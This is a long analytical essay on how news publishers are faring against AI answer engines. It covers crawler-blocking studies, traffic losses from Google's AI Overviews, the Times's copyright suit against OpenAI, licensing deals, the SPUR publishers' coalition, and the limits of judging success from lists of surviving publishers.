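Refusing access is a useful threat only if the publisher can afford to carry it out. Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, tested this on 30 large news sites, including those of CNN, the BBC and the Times. They used archived copies of robots.txt to find the week each site first disallowed an AI crawler. About 75 per cent blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, starting in mid-2023. The share was below 60 per cent among the 500 largest news sites and below 10 per cent among the top retailers.

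Sites blocked AI crawlers at different times, so Zhao and Berman could compare the change in visits at each site that had blocked them with the change over the same weeks at sites that had not. If the *Courier*'s visits fell by 10 per cent after it blocked the crawlers, for example, while visits to the other sites fell by 3 per cent, the method would attribute roughly seven percentage points of the fall to blocking. They repeated the test with three sources of data, covering the six weeks after a block.

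| Source of the visit counts | Estimated effect of blocking | Range the data allow |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb, estimates of all visits | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush, estimates of all visits | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore, desktop browsing by American households | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

The Comscore row matters most because it counts only people. A site that blocks crawlers loses their visits, so a count that includes some of those visits could fall even if no reader left. The fall among people is about the same size, but the data are also consistent with no effect. A different statistical method gave a fall among people of about 2 per cent.

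Other checks suggest that the effect is real. Before the blocking began, visits to the blocking sites had not been falling faster than visits to others, and Zhao and Berman found no systematic fall when they gave sites invented blocking dates. However, the effect was clear only for the 50 largest sites. It disappeared for sites ranked 101 to 500, and when the researchers followed the large sites for longer, they could not distinguish it from chance after about 20 weeks.

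It is also unclear why blocking would drive readers away so quickly. Zhao and Berman think the most likely reason is that chatbots mentioned the blocked sites less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. But blocking a training crawler cannot change what an already trained model writes, and few people reached news sites through chatbots at the time, so a 7 per cent fall within six weeks is hard to explain this way.

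The study stops in May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews. Far more people use answer engines now, so disappearing from them might hurt a publisher more, or it might hurt less if people who read an answer hardly ever click on its links. The Times has blocked OpenAI's crawlers for years, and its subscriptions have reached a record, although they might have grown faster without the block.

If the estimate is right, large publishers have a weaker position in negotiations. If access brought the *Courier* extra readers worth 7 instead of costing it 10, the paper would be better off giving its stories away than blocking the engine. If access is worth 12 to the engine, the even-split price would drop from 11 to 2.5. Zhao and Berman accept that some publishers may put up with fewer visits for a while to get better terms later.

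### Refusing Google

Blocking Google is much more dangerous because its search results and its AI answers draw on the same index. Suppose the *Courier* gains 40 from ordinary search results and loses 10 to AI answers. If it has to accept both or neither, leaving would save 10 but lose 40. The *Courier* will therefore stay even if it isn't paid, so Google has no need to pay it.

Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, and the education company Chegg sued Google over this problem in 2025. They accused it of using their content in AI answers without paying or giving them a meaningful way to opt out, according to Slashdot's *Judge Dismisses Chegg and Penske Antitrust Lawsuits Targeting Google AI Search* (2026). Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both cases on 30 September 2026. He wrote that the companies had shown only that they expected visits in return for free content, and Bryant's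 *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed* (2026) quotes him: "But an expectation is not an agreement." On this reading, a court could not enforce the "social contract" that Yahoo's Jim Lanzone said AI answers had broken.

It was publishers' second major defeat over AI Overviews that year, according to *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026). American publishers now have little chance of using competition law to make Google pay.

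A setting Google has been testing may help more, because it keeps a site out of AI answers without lowering its rank elsewhere. The *Courier* could then keep the 40 from search and avoid losing the 10. The lowest price it would accept would again be 10, but Google might answer from other sites rather than pay that much.

### Why facts are free

Copyright protects the way a writer expresses facts, but not the facts themselves. Anyone may repeat that inspectors found cracked cables on the Tessel Bridge and had warned the roads agency two years earlier, even though the *Courier* took six weeks to establish this. But reprinting the *Courier*'s article requires permission unless an exception applies. The American Supreme Court has held that the main purpose of copyright is to promote knowledge, not to reward authors' labour. If the first newspaper to report a war owned the fact that it had started,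 no other newspaper could report it without permission.

An answer engine usually gives only the facts, but to extract them it copies the article. American courts may excuse such copying as fair use, an exception that depends mainly on four questions:

- What is the copy for, and does it serve a new purpose?
- Is the original mostly factual or mostly creative?
- How much of it did the copier take?
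- Does the copying harm the market for the original?

The answer could differ for training and retrieval. A trained model can write computer code as well as discuss the news. An engine that fetches the *Courier*'s story at noon uses it to tell someone what the *Courier* reported that morning, which is much closer to the newspaper's own purpose.

### The Times and OpenAI

The Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, and Judge Sidney Stein in New York is hearing the case together with other publishers' cases. The publishers say the companies took a total of 10.8 million articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. On 4 September 2026 the publishers, OpenAI and Microsoft each asked Stein to decide central questions in their favour without a trial.

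OpenAI argues that training serves an entirely new purpose, because journalists write for human readers, while a model learns language and facts from the text. Its expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying in 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Avi Goldfarb, an economist OpenAI hired, followed individual users and found that people who started using ChatGPT did not visit the publishers' sites any less. OpenAI adds that over 95 per cent of the Times works in the case appeared before OpenAI was founded in 2015, so a chatbot trained on them can't hurt demand for today's news.

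That last point applies only to training. For pages that ChatGPT fetches on the day they appear, OpenAI relies on a 2015 appeals court decision about Google Books. Google had scanned whole books and showed searchers short extracts. The court accepted that an extract might cost an author a sale by supplying a historical fact, but held that copyright does not protect against that kind of loss. OpenAI also says that in over 96 per cent of the alleged copying by its browsing service, it received only a short extract from the search engine Bing.

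The Times argues that the companies copied its work on a huge scale to build commercial substitutes for it. Two California judges found in 2025 that training was fair use, but the Times replies that the plaintiffs in those cases did not show that AI output competed with their products, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). It wants Stein to follow the Supreme Court and the appeals court for New York, but that appeals court also decided the Google Books case, so following it could help either side.

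Neither side's evidence is neutral. OpenAI paid for Goldfarb's study, and the public version of its filing redacts many traffic and revenue figures. The publishers withdrew one study after OpenAI complained that their lawyers had funded it without disclosure, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

The American government has taken OpenAI's side, arguing that the public benefit of training outweighs any competitive harm to publishers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court in October that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, notes that OpenAI left this filing out of a selection of briefs it published the next day. Stein had not ruled by early November, but Axios expected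 him to decide within months whether some or all of the case should go to trial in 2027.

A ruling that drew Wikimedia's distinction would probably be better for newspapers than it sounds. They would lose any claim over the training of past models but keep one over retrieval, which recurs with every news story and is the use most likely to replace a visit to their sites. If Stein found both uses fair, AI companies would have no legal reason to buy a licence and would pay only for articles that blocks and paywalls actually kept them from reaching.

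Even a small chance of losing in court is expensive for an AI company. American law normally sets damages of at least $750 for each infringed work, or $8.1 billion for 10.8 million works. A company with a 5 per cent chance of owing that much should be willing to pay up to $400 million to avoid the risk. The damages could be far lower, since a court might count a whole issue of a newspaper as one work.

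The Times has also sued Perplexity, and The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026) reports that USA Today and several newspapers it owns sued OpenAI in October 2026. But suing has economies of scale. Axios' *NYT CEO confident in legal battles against OpenAI/Microsoft, Perplexity* (2026) reports that Meredith Kopit Levien, the Times's chief executive, put its legal costs on AI at $20 million over two and a half years. That is $8 million a year, or 58 cents per subscriber. The same spending would cost a city paper with 50,000 subscribers $160 per subscriber each year.

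### Who has signed

OpenAI had signed about 20 deals with publishers by October 2026 and faced about as many lawsuits, according to *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026). The largest deal on record is News Corp's with OpenAI, worth up to $250 million over five years, according to *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (Everything PR, 2026). Everything PR, a public relations trade site, warns that most of the sums it lists are unconfirmed.

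The Times has one AI licence, signed with Amazon in May 2025. It allows Amazon to show summaries and short excerpts of the Times' work in products such as the voice assistant Alexa, and to train its models on that work. The licence covers the cooking app and *The Athletic* as well as the news, according to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025).

Licensing to one company while suing another is common. News Corp and CNN do it too, according to Everything PR's *AI Licensing Tracker*. It makes sense if some companies will voluntarily pay more than others. It could also help in court, because a paid licence is evidence that copying without one deprives the publisher of income. A lawsuit can itself lead to a deal. The Brazilian daily *Folha de S.Paulo* ended its case in May 2026 by signing with OpenAI, the first reported settlement of this kind.

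New buyers of news licences have appeared in the past year. Meta has signed publishers, Microsoft has opened a marketplace, and Google's paid trial for AI in news covered more than 400 publications by October 2026. Anthropic reportedly signed the Associated Press in November. This should help publishers bargain, since a newspaper that turns down one buyer can try another. But a licence to one engine does not stop the others from finding the same facts, so buyers compete less than they would for something only one of them could have.

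Some publishers sell access by the page instead of for a yearly fee. The French research used a value of four to eight euro cents for a visit to a European newspaper's site. If one AI fetch in five replaced a visit, the newspaper would need roughly 0.8 to 1.6 cents per fetch to break even, and more if a marketplace took a commission. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) warns that the prices and commissions now taking shape will be hard to change once people are used to them.

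Pay-per-use could suit small publishers because it doesn't require negotiating a contract with each one. So far they have received little. Sulzberger said that AI companies have used the work of many smaller news organisations without offering them anything, and that the vast majority of publishers expect no significant income from AI platforms. If Google's trial covers 400 titles, it must include some smaller ones, but its payments could be tiny.

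### Should AI companies pay?

Sulzberger told the news executives in Marseille that an AI model needs talented people, chips, energy and data. AI companies pay for the first three, often lavishly, but take most of the data without asking. Private investment in American AI reached nearly $350 billion in 2025. Based on the few deals whose size is known, he estimated that less than half of 1 per cent of such investment goes to the people and companies whose work supplies the data, which would be under $1.75 billion.

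He rejected the argument that AI companies take only facts, because he thinks a chatbot gets those facts only after its maker copies whole articles, including their wording. He also thinks the companies are damaging their own supply of new information.

OpenAI replies that "Nobody owns facts, just as nobody owns language, grammar, or style." In its view, a reporter's hard work does not give her employer a monopoly on what she discovers. It argues that giving anyone who asks access to the world's facts is the kind of progress copyright exists to promote, and says that over a billion people use its models. OpenAI also says that the news industry's financial troubles began long before ChatGPT, that the Times uses its models, and that the newspaper is seeking "an undeserved payday".

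OpenAI may be right that the law lets anyone repeat a fact, and Sulzberger may also be right that somebody has to pay for finding it. Advertising and subscriptions have paid for that work, which copyright was never a good way to fund. Answer engines threaten both sources of revenue even when they don't copy any sentences.

The wealth of AI companies affects the price less than Sulzberger implies. A rich AI company that gains 12 from the *Courier* will still pay no more than 12. His practical proposals would do more to raise the price. He wants laws that make bots identify themselves and require AI companies to tell publishers when and how they use the publishers' work, which would make it easier to enforce a refusal and prove a breach. He also advises publishers to be careful about the deals they make and, above all, to act together.

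### Bargaining together

On 12 October 2026 the Times, *The Economist* and the news agency AFP joined the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR), which *The Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, *The Telegraph*, the BBC and Sky News had launched in February. It now has more than 80 members in over 20 countries, including small publishers such as Blog Preston, a local site in the north of England (Granger, 2026, *AI doesn't adhere to borders*).

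The ten newspapers from the previous section show why a group might get a better price. An engine that could read all ten found 97.2 per cent of the facts, and losing any one newspaper lowered that figure by only 1.2 points. Suppose each point is worth 1 to the engine, providing access costs the newspapers nothing, and the two sides split the gain evenly.

| Newspapers that bargain as one | Points the engine loses if they withdraw | Price for each newspaper |
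|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 46.2 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 97.2 | 4.9 |

When all ten newspapers act together, each gets about eight times as much as it would alone. Each gets only a little more than twice as much if five act together, because the engine can still read the other five. So a coalition has to include most of the available sources before it gains much power, and SPUR's 80 members are a small fraction of the world's publishers.

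A successful coalition would also tempt its members to leave. If nine newspapers withdrew from the engine and it had no other source, the tenth would be worth 30 points to it and could charge 15 on its own, three times its share of the joint deal. Something like this may already happen without a coalition, since Perplexity sent more visits to other large sites when some large sites blocked it.

Competition law is another obstacle, because competitors who agree on a price, or agree not to sell, risk prosecution in many countries. This may be why SPUR concentrates on common standards. David Buttle, who leads a project for SPUR but was speaking for himself, told the Reuters Institute that news publishers should learn from the music industry, which made it harder to use its work without paying. Music companies had an easier task, because a listener who wants a particular song will not accept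 a summary of it.

SPUR's first technical product is its Content Telemetry Standard, a common way for AI agents to record and report which publishers' work they use. It will work only if AI companies adopt it. Currently, the *Courier* can count the crawlers that visit its site, but it cannot see how many answers used the bridge story or how many people read those answers. It therefore has to decide whether an AI company's offer is fair without knowing how often the engine used the paper's reporting.

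## Which publishers have kept their readers and revenue?

The *Courier* can count its visitors and subscribers, though it cannot see how often answer engines use its bridge story. If size and reputation protect newspapers, large and trusted ones should have lost fewer readers than the rest since May 2024, when Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States.

### Losses by size

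Chartbeat, whose software counts readers on thousands of websites, compared how many visitors search engines sent to publishers of different sizes. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* reports the change over two years. The last column shows what share of its total traffic a site would lose if 30 per cent of that traffic had come from search.

| Publisher | Page views a day | Fall in search referrals | Loss of total traffic |
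|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 to 10,000 | 60% | 18% |
| Medium | 10,000 to 100,000 | 47% | 14% |
| Large | More than 100,000 | 22% | 7% |

Small sites may do worse than the figures in the last column, because a site that few people know by name probably gets more than 30 per cent of its visitors from search.

The table supports the idea that size protects publishers, but Chartbeat's "large" group is broad enough to include a good regional paper. *The New York Times* had about 13 million visits a day in July 2026 and would still count as large if it lost 99 per cent of them. These figures therefore cannot show whether the Times has done better than its big rivals.

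The biggest sites have lost more search traffic than Chartbeat's large publishers. The trade publication Press Gazette found that search visits to the ten biggest American news sites fell by 31 per cent in the two years to July 2026. Visits from search to the top 50 fell by 42 per cent, according to *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The comparison is rough because Chartbeat measures its clients' sites directly, while Press Gazette relies on estimates from Similarweb.

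Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40 per cent between July 2025 and July 2026, twice the previous year's fall, according to newer Chartbeat figures reported in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Successive falls of 20 and 40 per cent leave a publisher with 48 per cent of its original search referrals. Abu-Fadel does not break the figures down by publisher size, so large publishers may have lost some of their earlier advantage.

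Established publishers reported milder losses. Xu and colleagues cite a survey of premium publishers by the trade association Digital Content Next, in which the median member's Google referrals over eight weeks in mid-2025 were 10 per cent lower than a year earlier.

### How many visits have news sites lost?

American visits to top news sites fell from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, according to a Similarweb chart in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026). The chart's description labels these figures total traffic, and they cover roughly 100 sites, according to *Axios says AI is breaking the link economy* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

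The figures are most likely monthly averages per site. The top 50 sites averaged 62 million visits, and a list twice as long would have a lower average. The figures can't be monthly totals, because the Times alone had 406.3 million visits in July 2026. They don't fit daily totals either, since 47.6 million visits a day would come to about 1.5 billion a month, less than half of Similarweb's estimate for the top 50 sites. The fall is 30 per cent whichever unit is used.

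The starting month affects the measured fall in traffic. News sites have more readers around an election, and Americans elected a president in November 2024. Press Gazette's figures start from July 2024, when Joe Biden withdrew from the race and a gunman shot at Donald Trump. Visits to the top 50 sites fell 37 per cent, from 4.9 billion that month to 3.1 billion in July 2026. Chartbeat, which compared whole years, found that weekly page views across its publishers fell by only 6 per cent between 2024 and 2025.

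Search accounts for less of the loss than publishers' complaints suggest. It supplied about 30 per cent of the top 50's visits in July 2026, or roughly 0.9 billion. If search visits had fallen 42 per cent in two years, they had started at about 1.6 billion, so the sites lost 0.7 billion visits from search and 1.1 billion from other sources. These figures are approximate because the 30 per cent is an average across sites of very different sizes, but even a large error would leave much of the loss among people who used to come directly, from social media or through other links.

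### How much of the loss did AI cause?

Wikipedia is a better test of AI Overviews than news sites because it has the same articles in several languages. Google gave the summaries to all American users in May 2024 but began making them standard in the European Union only in early 2025. About 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while the German edition's readers are nearly all in Europe. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares search visits to 499,927 English articles with visits to the German versions.

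| Average search visits per article each month | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

German articles also lost visits, though hardly any of their readers had AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat the German fall as what would have happened to English articles without AI Overviews. English articles kept 84.3 per cent of their visits and German ones 89.2 per cent. The ratio of these figures is 0.945, so AI Overviews reduced English Wikipedia's search visits by about 5.5 per cent. The same comparison with French gives 4.8 per cent. The total fall in English visits was 15.7 per cent, about three times the loss attributed to AI Overviews.

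The method assumes that visits to the two editions would have moved together without the summaries, though they had not done so perfectly before May 2024. The result holds if later differences in trend were no more than about 40 per cent as large as the biggest earlier one, but larger differences could account for it. However, the researchers found no effect when they ran the analysis as if the summaries had arrived in March.

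The 5 per cent fall also understates the effect on readers who saw the summaries, because most of English Wikipedia's readers live outside the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole fall, their search visits dropped by about 13 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because Google began extending the summaries to other countries in August 2024.

The randomised experiment that Xu and colleagues cited measures the effect on clicks more directly. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. The extension removed every AI Overview for 374 of them and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95 per cent of people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

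| Clicks to other websites per search | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google produced an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Google produced no Overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The bottom row is a check on the experiment, since the extension changed nothing on those searches. The two groups clicked about equally often there. An Overview reduced clicks only when it was at the top of the results, where it appeared more than 80 per cent of the time.

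Google showed AI Overviews for 42 per cent of searches. Across all searches, they removed about 10 of the 62 clicks per 100 searches that websites would otherwise have received, a loss of roughly 16 per cent. People did not search more often to make up for it. Agarwal and Sen later reported that people who still clicked did not stay longer on the sites they visited, although Google had said that AI Overviews bring publishers better visits.

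The 16 per cent figure covers all kinds of websites, but only on desktop computers. The loss from news searches is probably smaller, because Google often does not show Overviews for searches about the latest events. The figure also measures the full effect of having Overviews compared with not having them at all. Google was already showing them in July 2025, so their further spread could hardly account for a 40 per cent fall in referrals over the following year.

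Some of the rest may be due to AI in ways the experiment could not detect. People who have learned to expect an answer at the top of the page may click less on every search, and two weeks without summaries would not undo that habit. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, the marketing firm Seer Interactive found that click-through rates fell 41 per cent in a year even on searches without an Overview, for reasons that remain unclear. Agarwal and Sen also sent a third group to Google's AI Mode. Those who stayed in the study clicked on far fewer publishers' links, but many left, so the result is only suggestive.

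Chatbots can replace web searches. The Review describes research by Nicolas Padilla of London Business School and three colleagues, who followed 2,041 Americans as they started using ChatGPT or a similar chatbot in 2023. For about five months they searched as much as before. Then their searches fell by 21.7 per cent, mainly because they stopped typing questions into search engines, though they still searched for websites by name.

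In one study, visits to the 500 most popular websites did not fall significantly, but traffic to the smallest sites fell by 41.8 per cent. This is the best evidence that size protects a website from chatbots. However, the smallest sites were about 4.5 million mostly obscure websites, very few of which could have been newspapers, and the study used data from 2023, when chatbots were much worse than they are today.

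News sites were already losing readers before AI Overviews existed, when few people used chatbots for news. Zhao and Berman found a moderate fall in direct traffic before May 2024, while visits from search stayed level. After that, both fell. Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that AI is not the root of publishers' problems and that audiences are part of the cause. Jim VandeHei of Axios (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, writing in *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links* that Google "has basically stopped sending people to websites".

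The evidence supports a position between them. AI Overviews clearly reduce clicks, but publishers would have lost many readers without them.

### *The New York Times* in 2026

The New York Times Company has kept growing. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was about 10 per cent higher than a year earlier, and its net income rose by 19.2 per cent to $97.4 million, according to Katz. Its operating profit rose by 16.4 per cent to $121.9 million, according to *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増* (久遠, 2026), an article on a Japanese media site.

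The company added 420,000 digital subscribers in that quarter, after a slow spring. PPC Land gives the earlier figures.

| Quarter | Digital subscribers added |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 230,000 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 460,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 450,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 310,000 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 280,000 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 420,000 |

The spring of 2026 was weaker than the previous autumn but better than the spring of 2025. The New York Times's revenue and adjusted earnings for the second quarter beat analysts' forecasts, but its shares fell by 7.5 per cent. Katz (2026), in *New York Times Down 7.5% After Warning Subscription Revenue Will Slow*, links the fall to the company's forecast that subscription revenue would grow by 9 to 11 per cent in the third quarter, compared with 11.2 per cent in the second. Share prices depend on profits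 many years ahead, so a small change in expected growth can have a large effect on them.

Most of the growth in the New York Times's digital subscription revenue came from more subscribers rather than higher prices. *New York Times adds 420,000 digital subscribers in third quarter* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the number of digital subscribers rose by 12.4 per cent over the year, while revenue from each rose by only 1.4 per cent, to $9.93 for roughly a month. If the spread of fakes had made people willing to pay much more for a trusted name, revenue per subscriber might have risen faster, though the company may prefer to recruit people with low prices.

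Digital advertising revenue also rose by 20.7 per cent to $114 million in the second quarter, and Owen reports that licensing and affiliate revenue rose in the third. The company wants 15 million subscribers by the end of 2027, which requires adding about 250,000 each quarter. It has added more than that in every quarter since the middle of 2025.

Meredith Kopit Levien, chief executive of The New York Times Company, named "human-made journalism" as one of the company's advantages when she announced its results. An investor asked her whether subscribers might use AI agents to haggle over their subscriptions. She answered that the company had seen no effect so far and could block such tools. Her answer covered only haggling, so it doesn't show whether answer engines have harmed the Times.

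Wirecutter, the New York Times Company's product review site, has lost search traffic to AI and is looking for income beyond affiliate fees. The company spent $3.8 million in the quarter on its case against OpenAI. Owen puts its spending on AI lawsuits since 2024 at $36.7 million, well above the $20 million Kopit Levien had mentioned to Axios.

Visits to the Times website have grown much less than subscriptions. The site had 406.3 million visits in July 2026, only 0.5 per cent more than three years earlier. Search Engine Land reported 462 million for July 2025, 7 per cent fewer than the year before. If those estimates are comparable, visits fell by about 12 per cent in the latest year, not much less than the 15 per cent lost by the ten biggest sites together. The Times seems to have lost traffic too, but it has mostly avoided the loss of revenue that usually follows.

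### How lost visits reach the accounts

Lost visits hurt subscription revenue slowly, because most existing subscribers stay from year to year. In the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s quiz experiment, the control group cancelled at a rate of roughly 9 per cent a year. At that rate, the paper needs about 26,500 new subscribers a year to keep its online total at 285,000.

If 30 per cent of new subscribers arrive from search and half of these stop coming, the paper recruits 22,500 people a year instead of 26,500. It ends the first year with 281,000 subscribers, a loss that a small price rise would hide. After five years it has 268,000, and in the very long run 242,000, 15 per cent fewer than at the start.

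The Munich paper may not get 30 per cent of its new subscribers from search, and people who take a newspaper's quiz are probably more loyal than most. But the same reasoning applies to the Times, whose good results in 2026 partly reflect readers it recruited when Google was still sending plenty of visitors.

### Well-known names that lost ground

| Publisher | Traffic | Business |
|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | Visits level, July 2023 to July 2026 | Subscribers and revenue growing |
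| *People* | Visits up 10% over the same period | Parent company's revenue growing |
| *USA Today* | Visits down 56%, November 2024 to July 2026 | Executives blame search for recent losses |
| *The Washington Post* | Search visits down by nearly half in three years | Cut staff |
| Business Insider | Search visits down 55%, April 2022 to April 2025 | Cut about 21% of staff |
| Vox Media | Blames a collapse in search traffic | Began selling parts of the company in May 2026 |

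Barbara Peng, who runs Business Insider, said the job cuts would help it "endure extreme traffic drops outside of our control", according to a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted by Claremont McKenna College. Managers who dismiss people have an obvious reason to blame something outside their control. Most of the three-year fall in Business Insider's search visits could also have come before AI Overviews, which Google launched only in the final year.

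*The Washington Post* fits least well with the idea that reputation protects a newspaper. It has a famous name, a long record of investigations, and paying subscribers, yet its visits fell by 40 per cent in the year to July 2025, compared with 7 per cent for the Times. Many of its subscribers cancelled in late 2024 after its owner, Jeff Bezos, stopped it from endorsing a presidential candidate. The cancellations had nothing to do with AI, but they show that an established newspaper can lose its readers' goodwill quickly. CNN's search visits fell by 61 per cent in two years. The Associated Press lost 41 per cent of its visits over the same period, though it still had more than in 2023, before it relaunched its site.

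TechCentral.ie (2026) reports that visits to Britain's top 20 news sites fell by 26 per cent in a year and that none of the 20 gained visits. The list includes some of the country's best-known names, so a famous name was not enough to keep traffic from falling.

Some publishers are still growing their revenue while losing visitors. Programmatic Spain's *Los grandes publishers crecen en ingresos, pero afrontan nuevos retos* lists the Times, People Inc., Reuters and News Corp as examples, but reports that they expect slower growth because of falling traffic and more demanding advertisers.

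A few small outlets have done very well. Marisa Kabas's newsletter, *The Handbasket*, more than doubled its paid subscriptions after she published the White House memo on frozen grants. Visits to Substack, which hosts newsletters by thousands of writers, rose by 179 per cent in three years to 95.9 million in July 2026, more than *USA Today* had. Search visits to Substack nearly quadrupled, so Google is still sending readers to some sites. These totals cover the whole service, and a few popular writers could account for most of the visits.

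Ezra Eeman, who works on AI for the publishers' association WAN-IFRA, thinks small outlets may have an advantage in AI answers when they know something that few other sources do, particularly about local subjects. But being cited will not bring them many visitors. Generative AI supplied an average of 0.4 per cent of visits to the top 50 American news sites in July 2026. The share was 1.7 per cent at Reuters, which OpenAI's models cited most in Yang's data.

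### What do the winners have in common?

A reputation for accuracy does not separate the growing publishers from the shrinking ones. The Post and the Associated Press are known for accuracy but lost many visits, while *People*, best known for celebrity news, gained some. Size doesn't separate them either, since CNN is the second most visited news site in the United States on Search Engine Land's list, and a one-woman newsletter grew faster than any of the large publishers.

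Subscriptions are a better candidate. They fund work that visitors from Google never read, and they give a publisher time to adapt. But the Post sells subscriptions too, and the Times probably gets a good deal of help from the games, recipes and sport in its bundle, which give people a reason to open the app on days when the news does not interest them.

Publishers prefer to credit their direct readers. Axios reports that visits from email, apps and messages are growing as a share of news sites' traffic, and the share of direct visits rose at 11 of the top 20 American sites. A rising share may mean very little, though, because it can rise without any growth in direct visits. If a site has 60 visits from search and 40 direct ones, and loses half of its search visits, the direct share rises from 40 to 57 per cent.

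Search traffic also includes people who were already looking for a particular publisher. The Times got 36.5 per cent of its traffic from search in April 2025, more than the average for the top 50 a year later, but someone who types "nytimes" or the name of one of its puzzles into Google has already decided where to go. Padilla and his colleagues found that chatbot users kept making this kind of search. A publisher that people search for by name is therefore safer than one whose articles happen to answer their questions, even if both get a third of their visitors from Google.

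Having direct readers is also partly a measure of success, so it explains little about why the Times kept its readers. The paper's own history can't show why they kept coming back, because the Times differs from its rivals in too many ways at once.

Publishers have responded to AI by changing what they offer. Zhao and Berman found that after ChatGPT appeared, news sites added far more interactive features to their pages than retailers did, but no more text. The Times is investing heavily in video, and Kopit Levien wants people to watch it as readily as they read it. Interactive features and video are harder to summarise than articles, but no study cited here tests whether they keep readers.

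### Why a list of survivors cannot settle it

Press Gazette chose its 50 sites by their size in July 2026. A site that was among the biggest in 2024 but then lost most of its visitors would have dropped off the list, so the fall among the 50 biggest sites of 2024 was probably steeper than 37 per cent. The top ten has the same problem, since a site can get there by losing less traffic than others.

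A list of successful newspapers can mislead even when every figure on it is right. Suppose that 15 of 100 newspapers thrive and that 12 of those 15 are widely trusted. These figures don't show whether trust helped the 12 succeed, because the same result could occur in an industry where trust makes a difference or in one where it doesn't.

| | Trusted papers that thrive | Other papers that thrive | Share of winners that are trusted |
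|---|---|---|---|
| Trust helps a lot | 12 of 40 (30%) | 3 of 60 (5%) | 80% |
| Trust makes no difference | 12 of 80 (15%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 80% |

Only data on the newspapers that failed can distinguish the two industries, but those newspapers drop out of rankings and stop publishing accounts.

A fair test would include every newspaper that existed in, say, early 2024, even those that have since closed. Researchers would record each paper's size, reader trust, direct traffic, and revenue from subscriptions and other products as they were before AI Overviews arrived, then see which of these predicted later losses. With a few hundred papers, they could compare, for example, trusted papers that relied on subscriptions with trusted papers that did not.

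Such a study could still confuse the effect of AI with other changes after 2024, so it would need some papers that AI Overviews affected less than others. Britain may soon make that comparison possible. In June 2026 its competition regulator ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features, and gave the company up to nine months to comply. Researchers could then compare publishers that opt out with those that stay, although the two groups will differ in other ways because publishers choose whether to opt out.

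Random assignment would avoid that problem. Google could switch AI Overviews off for randomly chosen searches and count the visits to each newspaper, but it has little reason to publish the results. Outsiders would need a much larger version of the browser experiment. In the original, people made about 29,000 searches that produced an Overview and clicked on some 14,500 links. If one click in 25 went to a news site, all the newspapers together would have received fewer than 600 clicks, too few to show whether the Times loses less than the Post.
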